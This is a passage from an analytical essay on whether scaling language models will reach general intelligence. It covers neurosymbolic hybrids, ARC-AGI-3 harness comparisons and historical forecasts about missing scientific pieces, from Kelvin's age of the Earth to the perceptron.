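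The fairest way to score that forecast is to use a definition from when he made it. A definition can be so broad that it absorbs every successful addition and no change ever counts as a shift, or so narrow that almost every new product counts as one. Even a 2022 definition has to take into account which techniques were already in use. The version of GPT-3 that Alexander tested in June 2022 had already had extra training to follow instructions, so such training can't count as a further shift.

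### Whether tools vindicate neurosymbolic AI

OpenAI began connecting its models to a program interpreter in 2023. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) argued that this was the neurosymbolic approach he had recommended for decades. He recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had compared such hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. In 2018, Hinton had said that recent progress came from data, "not from people putting programs inside", and an interpreter is such a program. Chollet also considers it obvious that a language model with an interpreter is neurosymbolic.

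Marcus's main evidence was a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. It showed scores with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test. The scores without tools seemed to level off far below the maximum as computing power increased, and the scores with tools were much higher. He concluded that pure scaling was producing diminishing returns and that symbolic tools were responsible for many recent improvements.

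The chart supports the second conclusion better than the first. Marcus acknowledged that the units on the axis for computing power were unclear, and without them nobody can tell how fast the returns were diminishing. Even a steady power law appears to level off on a linear axis. "Tools" is also a broad term. A web browser can raise a score by supplying facts, which is different from applying rules to variables.

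Marcus's crossword example shows more clearly what the symbolic component contributed. A version of ChatGPT that apparently wasn't running code produced a grid and listed REACT as one of the words, although the squares spelled RCRCT. By writing and running a program, o3 could quickly build working grids of this kind, because programs are good at checking that every row and column contains a word.

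The obvious reply is that using a calculator doesn't give people hybrid minds, because they still decide which sum to do and what to make of the answer. In a Hacker News discussion titled *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, an anonymous reader thought that Marcus was really surrendering. The reader wrote that if a Python interpreter was a win for his side, the big AI companies had been "winning" since 2022.

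The calculator reply is a good objection to inferring the nature of the mind from the tools it uses. It is a weaker objection to the symbolic-need claim, because an engineer who wants reliable accounts doesn't care whether the arithmetic happens in the accountant's head. If no network could keep reliable accounts without a calculator, calculators would be necessary for that work.

But the Grok 4 scores show only that tools help, not that they are necessary. Most accountants could do their work without a calculator if they had enough time and paper, and a larger network might likewise do the same work without a code interpreter. Tools also made little difference when o3 solved Beger and colleagues' puzzles presented as grids of numbers.

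Marcus doubted that attaching code interpreters to language models would lead to AGI. He pointed out that the network still has to write the program, and that its programs go wrong on unfamiliar problems. This is a fair criticism of current hybrids, but it also weakens the claim that they vindicate symbolic AI. If the hard part is deciding what to compute, and the network does that, adding more symbolic machinery may not remove the difficulty.

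It is also unclear which ordinary software counts as symbolic. Marcus calls GPT-2 a pure language model, although it needed a conventional program to pick each token and feed the text back in. Yet he thinks newer models borrow from symbolic AI when software generates several answers and combines them. Both involve a simple program that calls a network repeatedly, and he doesn't explain why only one counts as symbolic. In a footnote to *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true.

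Advocates of scaling have the same trouble applying their own principles. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, argues in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding a symbolic, "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". People wrote the Python interpreter by hand but didn't put any knowledge of crosswords or geometry into it, so a model that learns to use it could be an example of the bitter lesson or an exception to it.

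### A clear hybrid

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, is much easier to classify. Belle and Marcus report that its developers themselves describe it as neurosymbolic. One part is a deduction engine, which applies rules of geometry to work out what follows from the known facts. When the engine gets stuck, a language model suggests something to add to the diagram, such as a new point.

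To see why both parts help, suppose we want to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. We can connect the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner. This creates two smaller triangles whose sides match, so their angles match too. The rest of the proof follows by rule once we add the midpoint, but no rule determines which of the endless possible points to add. A network can learn to make good guesses about that.

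AlphaGeometry is good evidence that a hybrid can solve problems that require long chains of exact reasoning, but not that only a hybrid can. The system is also specialised, so its success provides little evidence about whether general intelligence would need the same division of labour.

When a problem needs both parts, we can't divide the credit between them either. The system needs the engine to turn suggestions into a proof, and it would get stuck without the language model whenever a proof needed a new point.

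In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a newer study that compares whole systems. Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University used a version of the Tower of Hanoi with blocks to test a hybrid with a symbolic planner against neural models of a type popular in robotics, which turn images and instructions into actions. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best neural model 34%. With four blocks, which the hybrid hadn't seen before, it succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never did. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

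The differences are large, but Marcus notes that the researchers built the hybrid specifically for the purpose. The results show that a planner can be far better than a general neural model at a puzzle that suits it, but not that adding a planner would help with problems for which nobody knows how to write one.

### One model, two harnesses

Memory management made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, though it looks like a minor addition next to a deduction engine. The benchmark is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, guess the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan a solution. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline, which the benchmark's designers set by testing about 500 members of the public.

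In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled its developers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's alternative kept the reasoning and replaced long histories with summaries (compaction). With it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

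ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a newer model under both conditions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features. The scores below are for games that aren't public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
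|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the high setting, the gap between the harnesses is 45 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% and credited the new model with a gain that came partly from the harness. At the high setting, the adapter run cost about $19,000 and the Standard run about $41,000, so the better memory did not raise the score by using more computing power.

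How much of the progress from Sol to Astra was due to memory? A rough answer comes from combining the two companies' tests at maximum effort, although they used different sets of games:

| | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The total gain is about 85 points. If we improve Sol's memory first and then replace the model, memory accounts for 25 points and the model for 60. If we replace the model first, memory accounts for 36 points and the model for 49. So memory's share is 29% or 42%, depending only on the order of the changes, and neither figure is more correct.

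Removing a component can show that a system relied on it, but not that the ability resides there. Taking away someone's glasses may stop them from reading, but it doesn't remove their knowledge of English. Removal can also exaggerate how much a component matters. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness, which doesn't keep it available, puts them in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained to keep good notes might lose much less. To find out whether a component is necessary, researchers would have to train systems without it and see whether they still learn the ability.

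Which harness is fairer depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare companies on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. But the human players could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and models using the Standard harness can't. The human players had no program interpreter, and Astra didn't need one for either set of scores.

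ARC Prize found that Astra recorded objects, rules and plans in its notes using a compact algebraic shorthand of its own. One plan, for example, listed which coloured mechanisms to extend or retract, in what order and how far. In 2025, Marcus said that AI still lacked several abilities, including building symbolic models of a situation on the fly. Astra seems to have done this, at least for small games with fixed rules.

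Both sides can also cite this result as support. The Standard harness gives the model a memory it can read and write, and Astra filled it with symbolic statements. That is very close to Marcus's 2022 example of a paradigm shift. In May 2026, Marcus wrote on X that he didn't regard the laboratories' use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools as a failure at all. But nobody designed Astra's notation, and the harness only stored it. As far as the notes show, the network itself applied the rules, which fits the deep-learning claim better than the symbolic-need claim.

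In a separate test, Astra could run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. This setup is neurosymbolic by Chollet's definition, because an interpreter ran the programs. But people supplied only the general-purpose interpreter, and the network wrote everything specific to the game.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize agrees that this is a major advance and says that Astra, with the adapter, needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. But it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

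### Why a new paradigm might not take long

Alexander disagrees with the many people who conclude that AGI must be far away if Marcus and LeCun are right that it requires a paradigm shift. He argues that the shift could come soon. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so by Lindy's Law, a rule for how long things last, an equally important advance has a 50% chance of arriving within another nine years and a 25% chance of arriving within three. Three years is about as soon as many people who think language models are sufficient expect AGI.

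His estimate depends heavily on how big the missing advance is. He lists several landmarks on the way to today's models, and applying the same rule to four of them gives very different answers:

| An advance as big as | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
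| The multi-layer network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander uses only the middle two. He thinks AGI will very probably use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Someone who thinks the field went wrong before 2010 would have to wait much longer. So his argument works best against critics such as LeCun, who want to replace language models but keep deep learning.

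He also assumes that one advance is enough. Marcus wrote in 2022 that any one of several problems LeCun had listed might require an innovation that amounts to a paradigm shift. If AGI needs two independent advances as big as the transformer, the chance of getting both within three years is 25% of 25%, or about 6%, and it takes nine years for the chance to reach 25%. The two may not be independent, since a field productive enough to find one quickly would probably find the other quickly too. A single discovery might also supply both. But an advance as important as the transformer might not be the one that AGI needs.

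Discoveries may slow down if the easiest ideas are already gone. Alexander answers that fields usually attract more researchers as they mature, which roughly cancels this effect, and that AI research has grown at an unprecedented pace. AI systems may also speed up the search. He therefore thinks Lindy's Law is more likely to overestimate the wait than to underestimate it.

However, the number of researchers matters less if nearly all of them work on the same approach. Marcus complains that the success of language models has created an intellectual monoculture and deprived alternatives of funding. Alexander partly agrees. He says that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. Once scaling stops working, he expects them to turn to proposals they already have and find a replacement after a few months of confusion. That could happen if the right idea exists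 and only needs computing power. If nobody has had the idea yet, the field will have partly wasted the years when few people were looking for it.

Finally, he assumes that laboratories could adopt a new paradigm quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he says developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the computing power, so they could build a very large version of a new system almost at once.

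This is plausible for a new training method that runs on the same chips. It is less plausible for some possibilities that Genewein and colleagues mention, such as analogue computing or hardware modelled on neurons, because today's data centres might be of little use for them. Even software can be awkward to adopt. In a discussion of the essay on Astral Codex Ten, one reader considered what would happen if models could keep learning at work. Each company would need its own copy, which would have to start learning the job again whenever the developer released a better model.

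## Past scientific forecasts about missing pieces

Whether AI needs another advance as big as the transformer depends on how far present knowledge can go. Scientists have made similar judgements about the age of the Earth, the orbits of planets, aircraft and atomic power, and the outcomes are now known. People on both sides of the AI debate cite these cases, usually one at a time.

### Kelvin's age of the Earth

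In the mid-nineteenth century, many geologists thought the Earth was immeasurably old. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought such an old Earth would violate the laws of thermodynamics. The ground gets hotter with depth, so heat must be flowing out of the Earth, and a body with a limited store of heat can't have been losing it forever. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), Thomson used this heat flow to estimate when the Earth had solidified.

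He assumed that the Earth began as solid rock, T degrees hotter throughout than its surface is today, and that the surface cooled almost at once. After that, heat moved through the rock only by conduction. The French mathematician Joseph Fourier had already solved this problem. At depth x and time t, the rock is hotter than the surface by

$$v = T\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{x}{2\sqrt{\kappa t}}\right)$$

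Here κ measures how quickly differences in temperature even out in rock, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. Its slope at zero is 2/√π, so the rise in temperature per foot just below the surface is

$$G = \frac{T}{\sqrt{\pi\kappa t}}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad t = \frac{T^2}{\pi\kappa G^2}$$

Kelvin took T to be 7,000°F, κ to be 400 square feet a year, and G to be 1°F per 50 feet, so T/G is 350,000 feet. Squaring this and dividing by 400π gives 97.5 million years. Kelvin got 98 million because he rounded his constants slightly. He knew the measurements were rough, so he concluded only that the Earth had probably solidified between 20 million and 400 million years ago.

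Kelvin also had what looked like independent support. Physicists then knew of only one plausible source for the Sun's energy, the gravitational energy released when it formed. According to *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007), he calculated that this energy could have kept the Sun shining at its present rate for at most 100 million years.

Kelvin estimated that the Earth was between 20 million and 400 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. His formula still gives less than 100 million years with today's best values, so inaccurate measurements don't explain the error. His range allowed for errors in the numbers he put into the formula, but not for the possibility that the formula was based on a wrong model of the Earth.

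### Perry's objection

John Perry, an engineer and former assistant to Kelvin, found the mistake in 1894 and published his finding in 1895, after failing to persuade Kelvin privately. He didn't expect to find an error in Kelvin's arithmetic, so he examined the assumptions. He pointed out that if heat travelled more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface, the interior could keep the outer layers hot for much longer.

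One way this could happen was by convection, in which hot material rises and cooler material sinks. Suppose the Earth has a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a well-mixed interior. If R is the Earth's radius and L is the thickness of the lid, the time for the interior to cool from T₀ to T₁ above the surface temperature is roughly

$$t = \frac{RL}{3\kappa}\ln\frac{T_0}{T_1}$$

A lid that warms by 1°F every 50 feet is about 3,300°F hotter at the bottom than at the top, so T₁ is 3,300°F. With Kelvin's values for κ and the starting temperature, this gives an age of about 2.2 billion years. Heat reached the surface from the whole interior in Perry's model, but from only the outermost hundred kilometres or so in Kelvin's.

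Kelvin had already described convection in the same 1862 paper, as something that happened while the Earth was molten. But he thought it had ended when the Earth solidified, and he had two reasons to think the Earth was solid. Experiments suggested that rock shrinks by about a fifth when it freezes, so an early crust would have broken up and sunk. His study of the tides also showed that the Earth is very rigid. Perry answered that rock could resist the tides, which pull on it for hours, and still flow over a billion years. He hinted at one of Kelvin's own demonstrations, in which bullets placed on a layer of hard shoemaker's wax had sunk through it after a year.

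Kelvin did not take up this suggestion, but he could test another of Perry's, that rock might conduct heat better when hot. Perry's *On the Age of the Earth* (1895) gave the mathematics for a cooling sphere of such rock. Kelvin's reply, reprinted in Scientific American as *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, reported that the conductivity of basalt and marble hardly changed with temperature, while that of quartz and rock salt fell as temperature rose. New experiments had also shown that rock melts at a much lower temperature than he had assumed, so he now favoured an age of about 24 million years. *On the Age of the World* (1895) considered it almost certain that Perry's idea about conductivity had no evidence behind it.

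Better measurements moved Kelvin's estimate further from the truth. They also refuted one of Perry's suggestions, though his general objection was correct.

In a popular version of the story, Kelvin went wrong because he didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. Ernest Rutherford, the founder of nuclear physics, helped spread this version. He liked to describe a 1904 lecture where he noticed the aged Kelvin in the audience and tactfully said that Kelvin had put a limit on the Earth's age "provided no new source of heat was discovered".

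Radioactivity produces about half of the heat that now leaves the Earth, but as American Scientist explains, including it would hardly have changed Kelvin's answer. The radioactive material is spread through 2,900 kilometres of rock. If heat moved only by conduction, almost none of the heat produced below the top hundred kilometres would have reached the surface in 100 million years. *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* (2007) reaches the same conclusion, and *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists* (Stevenson, 2010) also identifies Kelvin's main error as ignoring every way heat moves except conduction. Scientists settled the Earth's age by using radioactivity to date rocks.

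The popular explanation is right for the Sun. Its energy comes from nuclear fusion, which nobody knew about when Kelvin made his estimate. His other estimate agreed with this one, even though the process it left out was one he understood.

The comparison with language models works best for the fitted formulas. Researchers can estimate the constants in a scaling law ever more precisely without finding out whether the formula leaves out something that matters for general intelligence. Agreement between two trends is also weak evidence if both could be wrong for different reasons. But Kelvin stated the assumptions from which his answer followed, so Perry could look for the false one. Critics of AI forecasts lack that advantage, because nobody has an equation that leads from prediction error to AGI. Nor does anyone have one that shows why scaling must stop short of it.

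### Neptune and Vulcan

Kelvin's calculation failed because of his assumptions about the Earth. When planets strayed from their predicted paths, astronomers had to consider a more drastic possibility, that the theory of gravity itself was wrong.

By the 1840s, Uranus was measurably off its predicted course. Some astronomers wondered whether Newton's law of gravity failed far from the Sun. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that the law was right and that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, then calculated where that planet should be. In September 1846, Johann Galle searched that part of the sky with a telescope in Berlin and found Neptune on the first night, within one degree of the predicted position.

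In 1859, Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves around the Sun faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. According to modern figures, it moves about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and the known planets account for about 532 of these, leaving 43. Le Verrier again suggested unseen matter, either a planet closer to the Sun or a group of smaller bodies. A country doctor soon claimed to have seen such a planet cross the Sun, and astronomers named it Vulcan.

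They looked for Vulcan for decades, especially during eclipses, and never confirmed a sighting. In 1915, Albert Einstein explained the missing movement with his new theory of gravity, general relativity. For each orbit, the theory predicts an extra movement of

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a(1-e^2)}$$

In this formula, G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, and a and e describe the orbit's size and shape. For Mercury, the formula gives 0.10 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 per century, and Einstein had no adjustable number he could use to make the result fit.

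Le Verrier's reasoning was as good for Mercury as it had been for Neptune, and if anything, his earlier success gave him more reason to expect another planet. Mercury's unexplained movement was only about 7% of the total, but explaining it required replacing Newton's theory of gravity. So the size of a shortfall doesn't show whether more of what we already have will make it up, and a model that solves 93% of the problems on a test may still need a new mechanism to solve the rest.

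Searches for Vulcan provided evidence that Mercury's orbit alone could not. Suppose an astronomer starts with even odds that Vulcan exists and thinks each search would have a 50% chance of finding it if it did. After three failed searches, the odds are one to eight, a probability of about 11%. Developers make a similar search when they respond to a model's failures by training a larger one. However, astronomers could eventually search everywhere between Mercury and the Sun that a planet large enough to explain the orbit could be, while an advocate of scaling can always say that the next model will be big enough.

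The searches made Vulcan unlikely, but they didn't point to general relativity. Some astronomers tried changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016, which fitted Mercury's orbit but none of the other anomalies. Similarly, a stall in AI progress wouldn't show what was missing.

### Newcomb's case against the aeroplane

Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected American astronomers of his time, also measured Mercury's unexplained movement. He is better known today for doubting that people would fly. He supported these doubts with an argument about size in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901).

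A flying machine twice as long, wide and high as another of the same shape and materials has eight times the weight but only four times the wing area, so each square metre of its wing must support twice as much weight. Newcomb concluded that the smallest machine would be the first to fly. He predicted that it would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine that could carry a man would require "some new metal or some new force".

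The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that flight gets harder as machines grow. A wing produces twice the lift if it moves about 1.4 times as fast, so the larger machine can fly if its engine supplies about 1.4 times as much power for each kilogram of weight. To show that a machine carrying a man was out of reach, Newcomb would have had to compare the power it needed with what engines could provide. Petrol engines were also becoming lighter and more efficient, according to a 1904 account by Octave Chanute, an engineer who advised the Wright brothers (quoted in Today in Science History).

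Newcomb's demand for a new metal depended on a similar oversight. He wanted a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that weighed at most a ton and was as stiff as a board. Aluminium, which was already on sale, would have been only slightly too heavy, though not stiff enough. But a wing needn't be a sheet of metal. The Wrights stretched cloth over two wooden frames, one above the other, and joined the frames with struts and wires.

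In October 1903, after a machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had fallen into the Potomac, Newcomb compared human flight to squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible. He added that past experience didn't prove flight was impossible, according to the extract in Today in Science History. Eight weeks later, Orville Wright sent his father the telegram that opens *The Achievement of Flight*, a chapter of aviation history. In it he reported four flights that morning, the longest lasting 57 seconds. By 1911, a pilot had flown from St Louis to New York, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* noted that his machine used no new forces or materials.

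Flight is a case of missing engineering, because known laws allowed a flying machine but nobody had worked out how to build one. A principle would have been missing if flight had depended on a law or process that nobody had discovered. The Wrights had to invent a way to control their aircraft in the air. They also measured the lift of different wings in a wind tunnel and designed efficient propellers.

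This doesn't make flight a success for scaling, since Langley was the one who scaled up a working method. His unmanned steam-powered models, which weighed about 11 kilograms, flew roughly a kilometre in 1896. His full-size machine had a far more powerful engine than the Wrights' but failed both times he launched it. Langley blamed the launching equipment, while others have blamed a frame too weak for its size, which is the kind of trouble Newcomb predicted for enlarged machines. In the AI dispute, the Wrights' control system would probably count as a new technique. Someone who said in 1900 that flight required a missing mechanism would have been right, and the Wrights had supplied it by 1903.

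Newcomb's forecast was wrong, but he also made a valid logical point: people who have seen many wonders can't infer from them that nothing is impossible. Pinker argued much the same about GPT-3 in the debate that Aaronson published. He admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what a large network could do, but said that this shouldn't be confused with a path to unlimited intelligence. Newcomb's example suggests that such a warning can be sound and still be little help in predicting what will happen next.

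### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933, Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester about recent experiments that had changed one element into another. The journal Nature reported his warning that anyone who hoped to get power this way was expecting "the merest moonshine".

Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, argues that the remark was reasonable in context, because Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons. Protons and atomic nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other and most of the protons never cause a reaction. Even if one proton in a million did, which is a generous estimate, a beam of protons carrying half a million electronvolts each would use 500 billion electronvolts to release about 17 million from a lithium nucleus. A bigger beam would increase both amounts in proportion, so it would still use more energy than it released.

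But Rutherford also concluded, more broadly, that people would probably never control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. He had good evidence about proton beams but much less about any other way of releasing the energy.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and began to look for another way. He thought of using neutrons, which physicists had discovered the year before. They have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could cause two more. After about 80 doublings, the reaction would have reached as many atoms as a kilogram of uranium contains. The experimenter would only have to supply the first neutron, so Rutherford's calculation wouldn't apply.

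Szilard didn't know of any element that did this. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, historian Alex Wellerstein examines the secret patent Szilard applied for in 1934 and finds a good idea surrounded by mistakes. One proposed reaction needed pairs of neutrons stuck together, which physicists had no evidence for, and another would have used up energy instead of releasing it. A more promising passage mentioned uranium and thorium, but Szilard cut it from the final version. Wellerstein thinks it would have been reasonable for experts to ignore the patent at the time. Szilard gave up looking for a suitable element in 1938, after his own experiments had failed.

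At the end of that year, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei. Even then, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility. If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* reports that Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" and that by "remote" he meant a 10% chance. Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942. According to ANS's *Anniversary* (2013), Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it.

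Fission was neither clearly a missing principle nor clearly a missing piece of engineering. Nobody had discovered the process in 1933, so no engineer could have designed a reactor around it. But physicists explained it within weeks of its discovery, using laws they already had. Fermi's group had probably split uranium in 1934, four years before anyone recognised the missing process.

Rutherford's mistake fits Alexander's argument that critics can be right about the present method and still wrong to expect a long wait. The comparison offers little support for scaling, since more powerful proton beams would never have produced a reactor. It also can't be used to predict timing. Fission either sustains a chain reaction or it doesn't, so one discovery changed the odds very quickly, and nobody knows whether any single discovery could do that for AI.

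### What Minsky and Papert proved

AI researchers have also had to judge whether neural networks were a dead end. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a simple network called the perceptron. One version had fixed detectors that each responded to part of an image, and one layer of adjustable weights that combined their signals. The perceptron output "yes" if the weighted total exceeded a threshold.

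Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two researchers at MIT, analysed such machines in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The best-known example of their limits has only two inputs, each 0 or 1. The machine should answer yes if exactly one of them is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, it must satisfy four conditions:

- 0 ≤ θ, so that it answers no when both inputs are 0
- w₁ > θ, so that it answers yes to the first input alone
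- w₂ > θ, so that it answers yes to the second alone
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, so that it answers no to both together

Adding the middle two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least zero, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so no amount of training will produce a solution.

Minsky and Papert's general results were much stronger. For example, they proved that a perceptron can tell whether an image has an odd number of black dots only if at least one of its detectors covers every dot, so adding more detectors that each cover a small area doesn't help. They proved similar limits for telling whether a figure is all in one piece.

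A network with a second layer can detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and the output unit turns on when only the first of these is active. Minsky and Papert knew that deeper networks could compute such things. But nobody had a good way to train them, because nobody could tell from an error in the output which of the earlier weights to change. Minsky and Papert wrote that, in their "intuitive judgment", extending the work to more layers would be "sterile", and they invited others to test this.

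In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train these networks. The method replaces the sudden threshold with a smooth curve and uses calculus to work out how much each weight in every layer contributed to the error. Their networks learned the two-input problem and the odd-number problem. Minsky and Papert answered in a new edition of their book that success on such small problems didn't show that the method would work on large ones. The objection was fair at the time, but the method eventually worked on large problems when used with larger networks.

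The theorems about perceptrons are still true, but many people treated a guess about networks with several layers as if it had been proved along with the results for one layer. Researchers have since proved limits on what a transformer can work out in a single pass, and shown that letting it write intermediate steps removes some of those limits. A critic who cites a proof about neural networks therefore has to check that it covers the systems people use, including their written reasoning and tools. Most failures that people cite against language models don't come with a proof.

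Both sides can cite this history, depending on where they start it. Someone who starts in 1969 sees a method that needed a new technique before scaling could help, while a 1986 start suggests that it mostly needed scale. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) summarises the usual account, in which the basic methods of deep learning existed in the 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, with bigger datasets and faster chips.

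### The bitter lesson

In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. According to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, he accepted that programs built on human knowledge may do well for a while.

Four successes would be impressive if Sutton had picked the fields at random. If general methods won in only half of all fields, four random picks would all be wins about 6% of the time. After four wins in randomly picked fields, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of a fifth at five in six. But if someone picks fields because general methods won in them, all four will be wins however many losses there are elsewhere. To learn how often the lesson holds, we would need to list problems before anyone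 knew which methods would win.

The examples also favour neural networks over symbols less clearly than people often suppose. Deep Blue won at chess mainly through a symbolic method, searching through positions according to explicit rules, and it used knowledge from strong players to judge those positions. AlphaGo, which beat a champion at Go in 2016, combined neural networks with a search program. Both machines applied more computing power to general methods, but they also used new ideas and weren't just larger versions of older machines.

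The word "eventually" also makes the bitter lesson hard to refute. If a hybrid system with hand-built symbols does better today, a supporter can say that this is the temporary success Sutton described. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin raise a similar problem with the scaling hypothesis. They consider the claim that loss will keep falling along a power law testable but not very interesting. The more interesting claim, that new abilities will unexpectedly emerge as loss falls, can't be refuted unless its supporters say which abilities will appear and when.

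The lesson is still useful as advice against spending years writing down expert knowledge that a program may soon learn for itself. An engineer can reasonably follow such advice if it is right more often than not. The claim that scale alone is enough for general intelligence needs much stronger support, because it concerns one particular method and a goal that nobody has reached. Success at chess, speech and vision shows that general methods can master separate tasks, but general intelligence isn't just another separate task.

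### Choosing the cases

Here is how the cases come out if we ask whether more of the existing approach would have been enough:

| Problem | Was more of the same enough? | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit of Uranus | Yes | One more planet |
| Orbit of Mercury | No | A new theory of gravity |
| Age of the Earth | No | Convection, a process that Kelvin knew about |
| Age of the Sun | No | Nuclear fusion |
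| Flight | No | Control, and better wings and propellers |
| Atomic power | No | Fission |
| One-layer perceptrons | No | A way to train deeper networks |
| Neural networks after 1986 | Largely | Data and computing power |

Continuing with the existing approach was enough in two of the eight cases. We can't use this count to estimate how likely it is that scaling will suffice for AGI, because people who look for stories about missing pieces will mostly find ones in which a piece was missing. Shipbuilders and chipmakers improved their products for decades mainly by refining what they already had, but forecasts that such progress would continue rarely make good stories. Adding ten cases like that would bring the count to 12 out of 18.

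The result depends as much on the wording of the question as on the choice of cases. If we ask instead whether success required a new law of nature, the answer is no for flight and for perceptrons, and the table gives much more support to the view that AGI will come from known methods with some further inventions. The result also depends on how much time we allow for the missing piece to arrive. It arrived within about a decade of Newcomb's and Rutherford's forecasts, but general relativity came 56 years after Le Verrier described the problem with Mercury.

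These cases are also famous partly because eminent people got them wrong. In his article, Newcomb mentions that Congress paid for an experiment in which a party went to Texas and exploded dynamite in the sky to make it rain. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called this absurd. The scientists were right, but hardly anyone cites them as a lesson about the future. If we remember mainly the sceptics who were wrong, scepticism will look like a worse guide than it is.

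If Anyone Builds It, a website by authors who warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, uses Szilard's story to show how a respected expert can dismiss a real danger. The story does show this, but Szilard's 1934 patent relied on particles that nobody had found, and an examiner couldn't have known that fission would make the idea work. Other inventors must have had ideas that depended on discoveries nobody ever made, and we don't hear about the experts who turned them down.

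## How to tell that a mechanism is missing

Old forecasts can't settle whether scaling will fall short this time, so anyone who expects it to needs evidence about language models themselves. A list of failures isn't enough. Someone who says that a mechanism is missing has to show that the models lack it, that more scale wouldn't supply it, and that general intelligence needs it. Four kinds of evidence would help:

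- A proof that systems of a certain design can't do something, whatever their training.
- An ability that stays flat as models grow, while their other abilities improve.
- A difference in kind between what the models do and what the ability requires.
- A working system, built on another principle, that does what language models can't.

All four can mislead. The test may be too narrow to show that the ability is absent, a later model may close the gap, or the work may not need the ability.

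### What a transformer can't do in one pass

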